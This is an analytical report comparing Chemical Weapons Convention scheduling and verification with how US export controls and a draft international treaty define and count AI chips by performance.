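Quantities are the most useful part of a declaration. If a site declares that it received 12 tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical, consumed 11 and had none left at the end of the year, someone has to account for the missing tonne. It might be waste or a bookkeeping error, or the owner might have diverted it. One stated aim of inspections at Schedule 2 sites is to confirm that nobody has diverted the chemical to prohibited activities. Inspectors arrive with at least 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours, during which they can check production and purchase records and take samples.

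Inspections under Schedule 3 are much weaker. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* does not list non-diversion among their aims. Inspectors check that activities match the declaration and that no Schedule 1 chemical is present. They give 120 hours' notice, normally stay for no more than 24 hours, and see records only if the host agrees that this would help. Declarations give output in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, so a plant that made 900 tonnes and diverted 100 would not have to change any figure in its declaration.

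The annex also limits how often inspectors can visit. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants together, a state receives at most three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of the number of sites it has declared, and never more than 20. A state with 100 such sites could receive up to eight inspections a year, while a state with 1,000 could receive up to 20, so its average site would be inspected about once every 50 years.

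The OPCW describes its routine inspections as cooperative and says that they do not take "an investigative approach". Any party that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection at any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The host cannot refuse, although it could under the CFE Treaty. Such an inspection could reach the army's chlorine depot, but the requesting state would need some reason to look there, and the inspectors would still have to judge whether 500 tonnes was too much for the army's waterworks.

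Declarations also depend on national law, because companies hold the figures and governments have to make them report. The OPCW (2019) reported that only about 59 per cent of parties had laws that fully covered the declaration rules for scheduled chemicals. When Schedule 3 chemicals are exported to a country outside the convention, the purpose test relies on a certificate from the buyer's government that the buyer will use them only for permitted purposes.

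Removing the purpose test would not fix these weaknesses. A convention with only lists would have the same inspectors making the same short visits, and it would also make every unlisted poison legal. The more serious risk is that governments treat the lists as the whole ban because lists are easier to apply. The American analysis predicted that most parties would use the schedules to decide what counts as a chemical weapon, even though Article II defines the term. According to The Trench, Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the purpose test, and this has influenced its position on chlorine.

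## Adding chemicals to the lists and disputes over borderline agents

The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018 was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. The convention's general purpose criterion still banned the attack, but no government had to declare small stocks of the agent or let inspectors into the laboratories that made it. That changed only when the parties added the agent to Schedule 1, 27 months after the attack.

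### How a chemical gets onto a schedule

Ordinary amendments to the convention are very hard to pass. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, an amendment needs votes in favour from a majority of all parties, no votes against, and ratification by every state that voted for it. Changes to the Annex on Chemicals, which contains the schedules, follow a simpler procedure:

1. Any party may propose a change. It sends the text to the OPCW's Director-General, who passes it on to the other parties.
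2. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
3. The Executive Council, which has 41 members, has 90 days to recommend that the parties adopt or reject the change.
4. The parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes final.
5. If even one party objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session.
6. An approved change takes effect for every party 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council or the Conference chooses another period.

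The periods in steps 2 and 3 both start when the proposal arrives, so a change that nobody opposes can take about a year.

One objection delays a change to the schedules but cannot stop it, because the Conference can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority if members fail to reach consensus. In the CFE Treaty's Joint Consultative Group, by contrast, a single state could block an update to the type lists indefinitely. Schedule changes also bind states that voted against them, and no parliament has to ratify them.

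### Two rival proposals after Salisbury

The Salisbury poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s but did not try to have them listed. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of poison. Any public list of dangerous chemicals carries these risks. The ban also covered unlisted chemicals, so keeping Novichoks off the lists did not make them legal as weapons.

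The former spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter survived. In June 2018 a woman in nearby Amesbury sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same agent, and she died nine days later. Britain accused Russia of the attack, and Russia denied involvement. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

In April 2018, Russia was among the first to call for a change to the schedules, and it wanted the OPCW's staff to draft one. Kelle writes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the governments making such calls had not fully realised that a party had to submit the proposal. Six months after Russia's call, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two families of Novichoks. Russia then proposed five groups of chemicals. The official decisions, printed in the Canada Treaty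 Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), record most of the dates.

| Step | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council | Recommended, 14 January 2019 | Rejected, 25 February 2019 |
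| Objection | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Revision | None | Fifth group dropped, September 2019 |
| Adopted by the Conference | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
| In force | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, found that four of the Russian groups met the criteria for Schedule 1 and the fifth did not. *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) cites a Canadian diplomat as saying that Russia refused to drop the fifth group. The Council rejected the whole package, which the Russian embassy in the Netherlands blamed on politics.

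Russia had let the joint proposal through the Council without supporting it, then objected a few days before the 90 days ended. It offered to merge the two proposals, but the sponsors of the joint proposal insisted on separate decisions. After Russia dropped the fifth group, the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus.

Russia argued, with some justification, that the two families in the joint proposal were so broad that they might include chemicals of fairly low toxicity, and that two families might still not be enough. Its own list included carbamates, a class of nerve agents unrelated to either family, which the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. Russia may have wanted to draw attention to American research, but the chemicals did meet the criteria.

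The 27 months from the attack to the new rules break down as follows:

- about seven months before any government submitted a proposal
- three months for the Council to recommend the joint proposal
- ten months for the objection and the wait for the Conference
- six months until the changes took effect

The joint proposal could have been in force by about October 2019, but Russia's objection delayed it by roughly eight months. The delay gave the parties time to agree on the four remaining Russian groups. The resulting additions to the schedules were the first since the convention entered into force in April 1997.

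### Banned before, declared afterwards

Before June 2020, a defence laboratory could legally make a kilogram of a Novichok each year to test gas masks, and its government did not have to declare the laboratory to the OPCW as a Schedule 1 facility. Since then, the government has had to declare the laboratory and accept inspections, and the kilogram counts toward the state's one-tonne ceiling for Schedule 1 chemicals. The existing ban on using Novichoks to poison people did not change.

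Kelle points out that some of the new Novichok chemicals already fell under a broad Schedule 2 entry for precursors, but declarations for those chemicals start at one tonne a year, far more than an assassin or a small laboratory needs.

Listing the chemicals also helped investigators. The OPCW has since added data on some of them to the reference database its laboratories use to identify samples.

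The long procedure may also have helped any state that wanted to hide a facility, because states did not have to declare facilities under the new entries if they had already dismantled them. Costanzi and Koblentz give the example of the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the site, a month after Britain's accusation and more than two years before the new rules applied.

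The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date the changes took effect for all parties. Canada, one of the sponsors, lists them in its treaty series as in force for Canada only from 5 February 2021. The series gives no reason for the later date, but Canada may have needed time to change its domestic rules.

### Families and single chemicals

An entry in a schedule can name one chemical or describe a family of chemicals. A family entry specifies the structure its members share and which parts may vary, so it covers every chemical that fits, including any nobody has made yet.

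Kelle's report estimates that the two families in the joint proposal cover about 300 billion possible chemicals, which is only a partial count. The first two Russian groups covered seven chemicals, all already in the joint families.

Single entries are easier to use. Most known chemicals have a registry number from the Chemical Abstracts Service, an American organisation that catalogues them, and a customs officer can compare the number on a shipping document with the number on a list. To apply a family entry, the officer needs a chemist or suitable software. However, a slightly altered chemical has a different number and may no longer be covered by a single entry. A chemical also has no number until the Service catalogues it, and several of the proposed Novichoks had none when the parties adopted the change. The OPCW added the numbers afterwards.

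The 2019 additions used both methods. Three of the four new entries cover families of chemicals, and the other covers a single Novichok from the Russian proposal. In April 2020, before any of the entries took effect, Costanzi and Koblentz warned that this left close relatives of that one chemical unlisted. They recommended listing its whole family and a related one.

In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a nerve agent. The OPCW reported that the agent resembled chemicals in the new entries but was not on any schedule. Using it as a poison was still illegal because the treaty also has a purpose test, and this case is the best evidence for backing the lists with such a test.

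Navalny recovered but died in a Russian prison in 2024. Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW says in its *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (2026) that Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden have since concluded that he was poisoned in custody with epibatidine, another unscheduled toxin.

### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine is also unscheduled, and attackers used it as a weapon in the Syrian civil war. The OPCW has a team that identifies those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In its fifth report, the team found that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring dozens of civilians.

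Bashar al-Assad's government denied using chemical weapons, and its ally Russia rejected the investigators' findings against the government. The main dispute was therefore over what had happened and who was responsible. Investigators had little need to argue about chlorine's place on a list, because dropping a cylinder of it on a town clearly serves no permitted purpose.

Russia also challenged the team's authority, arguing that the parties' 2018 vote to let the OPCW assign blame went beyond the convention. Later that year a Russian and Chinese attempt to curb the new power failed by 82 votes to 30, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia-Backed Move to Curb Powers of Chemical Weapons Watchdog Fails* (2018). Russia's objection is understandable, since checking declarations is a different job from naming culprits. But without a way to establish who used a chemical, states could break a ban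 based on purpose and deny it.

The Kafr Zeita finding came about nine years after the attack, and by then Assad had lost power. Syria's new government has cooperated with the OPCW. The organization's Executive Council restored the country's voting rights by consensus in July 2026, according to Eyon's *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the Assad government had never declared.

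### Gases that act on the brain

The convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement but does not specify exactly which ones. Tear gas clearly qualifies. The dispute has been over whether aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as the opioid fentanyl, also qualify. These drugs can make people unconscious.

In October 2002 Russian special forces pumped such an aerosol into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages. The siege ended, but 125 people died from the chemicals, according to Arms Control Today's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*.

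The OPCW's scientific advisers concluded that these drugs can have a very small safety margin as aerosols. A doctor gives one patient a measured dose, but an aerosol spreads unevenly through a room, people react to it differently, and police need it to work fast. The advisers also found that the drugs are not riot control agents, because their effects go beyond brief irritation.

On 1 December 2021 the Conference adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which declares such use "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against. The decision restricts aerosol delivery of these chemicals for law enforcement. It does not add any chemical to a schedule or affect other permitted uses, such as medicine.

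Russia had two main objections. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, Shulgin (2021) argued that supporters were bypassing Article XV by changing the treaty without an amendment. After the vote, he told the news agency TASS that the decision named no chemicals and that about 10,000 such substances had uses in farming, medicine and other fields.

The second objection is weak, because a farmer or a pharmacist does not release these chemicals as an aerosol to subdue people. The first is more serious, because ten votes against would have defeated a formal amendment and the decision does narrow what police can do. But the convention already required the types and quantities of a chemical to fit its permitted purpose, and it gives the Conference power to decide questions about the treaty. A gas likely to kill some of the hostages is hard to reconcile with that requirement, so the majority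 had the better argument.

Russia still disagreed after the vote. Shulgin predicted that the decision would have no practical consequences, and Russian officials have called it illegitimate. If Russian police used such a gas again, other states could cite the decision against Russia, and Russia could answer that it had never accepted the majority's reading.

### Tear gas in Ukraine's trenches

Riot control agents such as tear gas are illegal as a method of warfare. The convention defines them as unscheduled chemicals that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects, which soon wear off. States must declare the ones they hold for riot control.

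Tear gas is banned in war, even though it is considered safe enough to use at street protests and artillery is allowed. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General on Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2024) explains that tear gas can force soldiers out of their trenches, where the enemy can shoot them.

Ukraine accuses Russia of doing this on a large scale, mainly by dropping gas grenades from drones. By November 2026, Ukraine said it had documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 involving riot control agents and other toxic chemicals. Russia denies using illegal munitions and makes similar accusations against Ukraine. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Россия представила ОЗХО новую информацию о нарушении Украиной Конвенции о химоружии* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Russia gave the OPCW material about smoke grenades containing chloropicrin, a Schedule 3 chemical, and said the grenades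 had come from Ukrainian positions.

At Ukraine's request, OPCW experts have visited the country and produced three reports. For the second report (OPCW, 2025), they received nine samples that Ukraine had collected after three incidents in October 2024: four grenade shells, three soil samples and two vegetation samples. Two laboratories separately found the tear gas CS or traces of it. Some governments questioned the methods, partly because Ukraine had collected the samples itself. The Director-General replied that his experts had checked the chain of custody and the data embedded in photographs and videos.

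These reports make it very likely that someone used CS on the front line, but they do not identify who did. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes the Secretariat as saying its mandate was "never to look at where the grenades came from".

Ukraine's investigators went further in November 2026 with a 79-page report that blamed Russian troops for an attack in September 2024. Russia's envoy said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). Officials from 34 countries and the EU called for an end to the use of such agents and for the OPCW to identify those responsible (Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, 2026). The evidence of CS is strong, and most of the allegations are against Russia, but no OPCW investigation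 has yet determined who carried out the attacks.

### What a faster list would have changed

An earlier listing would have been most useful for the Novichoks. If they had been on Schedule 1 from 1997, any state that kept them for defensive research would have had to declare its facilities. Undeclared production above the small laboratory exemption would have been a violation in itself, so accusers would not have needed to prove a plan to poison anyone. A government running a secret programme might still have ignored the rule, but it could not have used the lack of a listing as an excuse.

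Listing chlorine would have produced many declarations from water companies and factories, but little information about a cylinder on a helicopter. A riot control agent cannot by definition be on a schedule, so listing CS would have ended its status as one and made its ordinary use by police legally doubtful. With drugs that act on the brain, the choice of substance matters less than how police deliver it, so the 2021 decision was a better tool than a list of 10,000 substances.

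The broad ban therefore worked well even though the schedules were slow to change. In all these cases, the convention already had a rule that applied, or that the parties could clarify without adding to the schedules. The convention was weaker at establishing who had broken the rules. In October 2021, 45 states formally asked Russia to explain the Navalny poisoning. Russia sent a long set of documents that, according to Kelle, did not answer their questions. The number of states pressing for answers rose to 55 the next month, but they did not follow up with a challenge inspection, which Kelle doubts would have produced more than circumstantial evidence.

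## How AI chips have been defined by performance

The same AI chip can train a language model, forecast the weather or render an animated film, so its purpose is as hard to tell as that of a tank of chlorine. Governments have defined these chips mainly by how fast they work. No treaty has yet defined them this way. The closest precedent is US export controls, which since October 2022 have required companies to get a licence before selling the most powerful chips to China.

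The US government writes the definition in these controls unilaterally and can change it quickly, and China has never agreed to it. The controls still show how well a performance definition works when a manufacturer with billions of dollars at stake designs products around it.

### What an AI chip does

A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights. To produce a word, a computer multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the text so far and adds up the results. Training uses the same arithmetic on a much larger scale to adjust the weights. An AI chip does many thousands of these multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others first sold for video games.

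A definition could use any of these properties:

- arithmetic rate, the number of multiplications and additions a second
- number format, the number of bits in each number (shorter numbers are less precise but faster to multiply)
- memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip reads data from its memory
- interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips
- manufacturing process, the generation of factory technology, usually named in nanometres

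The most important property of a chip depends on the job. Training a large model takes a lot of arithmetic and fast links between chips, because thousands of them share the work. When a finished model answers a question, the chip has to read weights from memory again for each new word, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed. A chip that is slow at arithmetic can therefore still be very good at running models.

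An inspector cannot see a chip's performance from outside. To check its speed, the inspector has to run a test on the chip or trust the manufacturer's data, whereas measuring a gun's calibre takes only a tape measure.

### Total processing performance

The usual measure, total processing performance (TPP), combines the arithmetic rate with the number format:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number because each operation consists of one multiplication and one addition. Nvidia's H100 can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 990 trillion single operations, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840.

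The formula multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes because the speed depends on that length. The H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying by bit length gives 15,840 in both cases. If the rule counted only operations, the same chip could have two ratings, one double the other.

The formula also excludes "sparse" performance. Some chips can skip certain multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often advertise the resulting speed, which for the H100 is twice the ordinary figure. Excluding it serves the same purpose as leaving ammunition and fuel out of a tank's unladen weight.

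The United States first used a different score, in its 2022 rule. Companies complained that they could calculate it in several ways, and one commenter thought only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security rejected the second complaint but accepted the first, and replaced the score with TPP, which it considered clearer.

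### The A800 and the 2022 test

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the earlier version of TPP and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. These thresholds closely matched the specifications of the A100, then Nvidia's most widely used data-centre chip, which scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

Since the controls covered only chips that met both tests, Nvidia could avoid them by changing one property. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the same computing speed but with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similar version of the much faster H100. Nvidia could legally sell both without a licence.

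Nvidia had complied with the rule, since chips below a published threshold are allowed. But the slower links hindered Chinese buyers fairly little, because engineers can set up a training run so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The bureau acknowledged in its 2023 rule that some uncontrolled chips had "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones.

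### Performance density and the H20

The 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, but kept the performance threshold of 4,800. Both the A800 and the H800 now needed a licence because of their performance alone.

A manufacturer could still have split a powerful chip into several weaker ones. A chip with a quarter of the H100's performance would have a TPP of 3,960, below the threshold, but four of them together would match an H100. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern transistors. The H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.5, and a chip with a quarter of its performance and a quarter of its area would have the same density.

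The rule put data-centre chips into two groups:

| Group | TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| Most powerful | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| Less powerful | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Allowed after notice, unless the bureau objects |
| Less powerful | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Allowed after notice, unless the bureau objects |

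The quarter-size chips fall into the top group because of their density. But if the manufacturer split the H100 into ten, each piece would have a TPP of 1,584, just under the lowest figure in the table, and would not be controlled at all. The density test makes splitting more expensive, since the buyer needs ten chips and all the wiring between them, but does not prevent it.

The bureau also wanted to avoid affecting video gamers. It exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they were "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", and let sellers export faster gaming chips to China after giving notice. Two chips with identical scores could therefore face very different rules because their makers sold them to different customers. These provisions add a test of purpose to an otherwise numerical definition, and a maker can change its marketing more easily than the chip itself.

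Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, around the new thresholds. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just over 1 per cent below 2,400. Nvidia kept the die as large as the H100's but gave it a much lower arithmetic rate, which reduced the density to about 2.9. The H20 therefore fell below the minimum TPP in one of the table's lower rows and the minimum density in the other.

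The H20 had about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic performance, but it could read its memory almost 20 per cent faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with 3,350. This made it a poor chip for training but a good one for running finished models. TPP and performance density do not measure memory.

In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government had told the company directly of this requirement, without publishing a new threshold. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion that quarter. Within months the government changed course and began to grant licences.

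### The H200 and a limit on memory

Memory bandwidth entered the published rules in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider sales of a chip to China case by case if it has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These chips still need a licence, but officials no longer presume they will refuse it.

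The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The table gives the figures for both, as listed in Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, alongside those for the earlier chips.

| Chip | TPP | Other tested property | Line in force | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Links, 600 GB/s | 4,800 and 600 GB/s (2022) | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | Links, 400 GB/s | 4,800 and 600 GB/s (2022) | No licence until 2023 |
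| H800 | About 15,800 | Links, 400 GB/s | 4,800 and 600 GB/s (2022) | No licence until 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Density, about 2.9 | 2,400, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 (2023) | No licence until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | Memory, 4,800 GB/s | 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s (2026) | Case by case |
| MI325X | 20,800 | Memory, 6,000 GB/s | 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s (2026) | Case by case |

The MI325X's TPP is only 1 per cent below the limit of 21,000, which the bureau presumably chose so that the chip would qualify. The drafters of the CFE Treaty similarly set their weight and calibre thresholds to fit existing tanks. But those thresholds stayed the same for decades, whereas the US government went from normally refusing chips with a TPP of 4,800 to considering some with more than four times that within about two years.

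The H200 has practically the same TPP as the H100. Its main advantage is its memory, which is larger and over 40 per cent faster, but TPP does not measure memory.

The rule's definition of memory bandwidth prevents some obvious tricks, such as moving a chip's memory outside the package and calling the connection something else. Any connection to memory counts as memory bandwidth, wherever the memory is, unless the designer has already counted it as interconnect bandwidth.

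Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips and confirm their TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The exporter must also explain any change to the model's specifications since its launch. Under the earlier controls, the bureau received figures from the manufacturer, and this control adds an independent measurement.

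The rule also caps the total TPP of a product that a company can export to China and Macau at half the total TPP of the same product that it has sold for use in the United States. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), Nvidia had sold an estimated two million H200s. If 85 per cent of them went to American customers, China could buy up to 850,000.

This ceiling deals with special export versions better than any of the earlier thresholds did. If Nvidia made a chip only for Chinese customers, as it did with the A800, the chip would have no American sales, so a ceiling of half those sales would be zero.

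### Chips in rented data centres

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, for example by renting time on one in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. By 2023, the bureau had noticed Chinese firms doing this and buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that the licence requirement applies to such subsidiaries wherever they are.

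A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also counts computing power by the data centre. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 757 H100s) to companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is for combined performance, so spreading the same computing over more of the controlled chips does not avoid it. But the licence requirement applies only to chips that meet the performance definition, so chips with a tenth of an H100's performance would still not be covered.

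A company could get around a limit on one data centre by using two. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule adds together "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a whole. On the day the rule took effect, the firm advised companies with several sites to check whether their sites were linked, and whether they should separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers.

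The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after buying the chips. Centres that already provide this much computing to the companies concerned have 90 days to get a licence. A separate part of the rule requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The US commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass the chips on, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

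Chip factories make chips to other companies' designs and may not know how the finished product will perform. The US rules presume that certain advanced chips belong to the most powerful group and are meant for data centres. A factory can overcome this presumption in several ways, but the November rule narrowed these options for chips from designers that the US government has not approved. The presumption works like the CFE Treaty's type rule, in that doubtful items count until someone shows that they should not.

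China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over unilateral controls on remote computing, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Definitions in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods, has drafted an agreement that both governments could sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text with notes. The agreement would limit the computation used to train AI models and, to make that limit enforceable, require states to move large groups of AI chips into monitored facilities.

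The draft defines an "advanced computer chip" as any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one, which includes many processors that have nothing to do with AI. It defines AI chips as the subset "designed primarily for AI computations", such as GPUs, but says the term "may also include" other hardware that can be effectively repurposed for AI. A bracketed note leaves a more precise definition to an annex that has not yet been written.

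Design purpose is an uncertain test for a GPU. Nvidia designs some GPUs for games and others for AI, but the gaming versions can also run AI models. The clause on repurposed hardware would let inspectors examine the gaming chips, but its use of "may" leaves open whether they must. Until the annex settles this, a state with a warehouse of gaming chips could argue that they are outside the definition.

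Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They say the agreement relies on the total computing capacity of a group of chips, whatever their label, provided that the chips could be configured for AI. The approach is sensible, but the wording does not fully follow it, because the definition of a covered group still begins with "any set of AI chips".

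The draft measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one H100 or a TPP of 15,840. A "covered chip cluster" has more than 16 of them, or 253,440 TPP. The draft also gives this limit as 15,840 trillion operations a second, which matches the TPP of a single H100 by coincidence. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second, which is multiplied by 16 bits to get its TPP and by 16 chips to get the cluster's speed.

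MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, puts the cost of such a cluster at very roughly $500,000 in 2025 and compares its size to what a well-funded university laboratory might own. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so very few households would come near the limit. An animation studio might exceed it, even if the studio had never trained a model. If its graphics cards each had a fifth of an H100's capacity, 81 of them would be over the limit.

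### One chip over the limit

A chip with half the performance of an H100 has a TPP of 7,920, so a laboratory that puts 32 of them in one room has 253,440 TPP. This equals the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The draft covers only clusters "greater than" that limit, so the laboratory does not have to hand the chips over to a monitored facility. A 33rd chip raises the total to 261,360 TPP and brings all 33 under the rule.

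The laboratory might respond by moving 16 of the chips to another building. The draft treats chips as one networked cluster in any of three situations:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The links between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second.
- Their owner has networked them to perform workloads together.

If the two buildings have a 10-gigabit connection and run unrelated jobs, neither holds a covered cluster. Their chips count together if the buildings jointly train one model, even though the link is slow. An inspector can find a fast cable, but needs access to the software to learn what the chips are working on.

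The phrase "in the same place" would also need a more precise definition. Many companies rent space in shared data centres. If ten tenants each kept four H100s in the same building, the building would hold 40 H100-equivalents, though no tenant could use the others' chips. It is unclear whether the draft would treat the building as one covered cluster or none. The US rule on data centres avoids part of this problem by counting the computing provided to a particular group of customers.

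### What 16 H100s can do

The limit of 16 is meant to make illegal training on unmonitored chips "infeasibly slow". The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. 16 H100s would need two years to do that many at their full theoretical speed, or four years at half speed, which is more realistic. By then the model would probably be badly out of date.

The argument is weaker for the draft's lower limits. The draft prohibits further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which the same 16 chips could reach in about five months at half speed. States must also report and get approval for any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which an unmonitored cluster could exceed in about two weeks. For those runs, the agreement would depend on honest reporting, informants and intelligence more than on the limit on cluster size.

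Scher and colleagues chose operations per second because they consider it the most relevant measure of a chip. They acknowledge that memory also matters for training, but think it matters less. Their choice is reasonable for an agreement mainly about training, but less suited to covering chips used for running AI, which they also want to do. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 by TPP, so a laboratory could keep 107 H20s without exceeding the limit, and each would read its memory faster than an H100 does.

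The draft's technical body can propose new definitions, and its director-general can immediately change the size that defines a covered cluster if waiting would be a security risk. Such an emergency change lasts 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The council's first members are the United States and China, and either can veto the change.

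## Which arms control rules would work for AI chips

No treaty has ever counted AI chips, so we can only judge how the older rules would work for them from treaties on tanks, missiles and chemicals. Researchers have already done some of this work. Judgments without a named source are this report's own inferences from the treaty cases, and a real negotiation could prove them wrong.

### Chips as objects to count

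*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. That is about 500 times the number of battle tanks the CFE Treaty allowed in its whole area, which was 40,000. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres gives the location of only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can also be traced, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

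Satellites can find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or very large chillers. A data centre with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents, more than 600 times smaller than that 10,000. *A Narrow Path*, another proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, would license clusters above 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and ban those above 10<sup>19</sup>. Those thresholds equal about 100 and 10,000 H100s running at 16-bit speed, so satellites could help to enforce the ban but not the licensing.

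A chip treaty has to count groups of chips, because a single chip cannot train a frontier model, whereas a single tank is usable in combat. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that restricting chips can work even if some get through, because a violator has to assemble a great many.

Chips also have a large civilian market, and inspectors can't see a chip's speed from the outside, but chips are still easier to check than the AI systems that run on them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that treaty verification has relied on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm, and that nobody can yet test an AI system for harmful behaviour in this way. But a laboratory can measure a chip's speed, and TPP adjusts that speed for the number format used.

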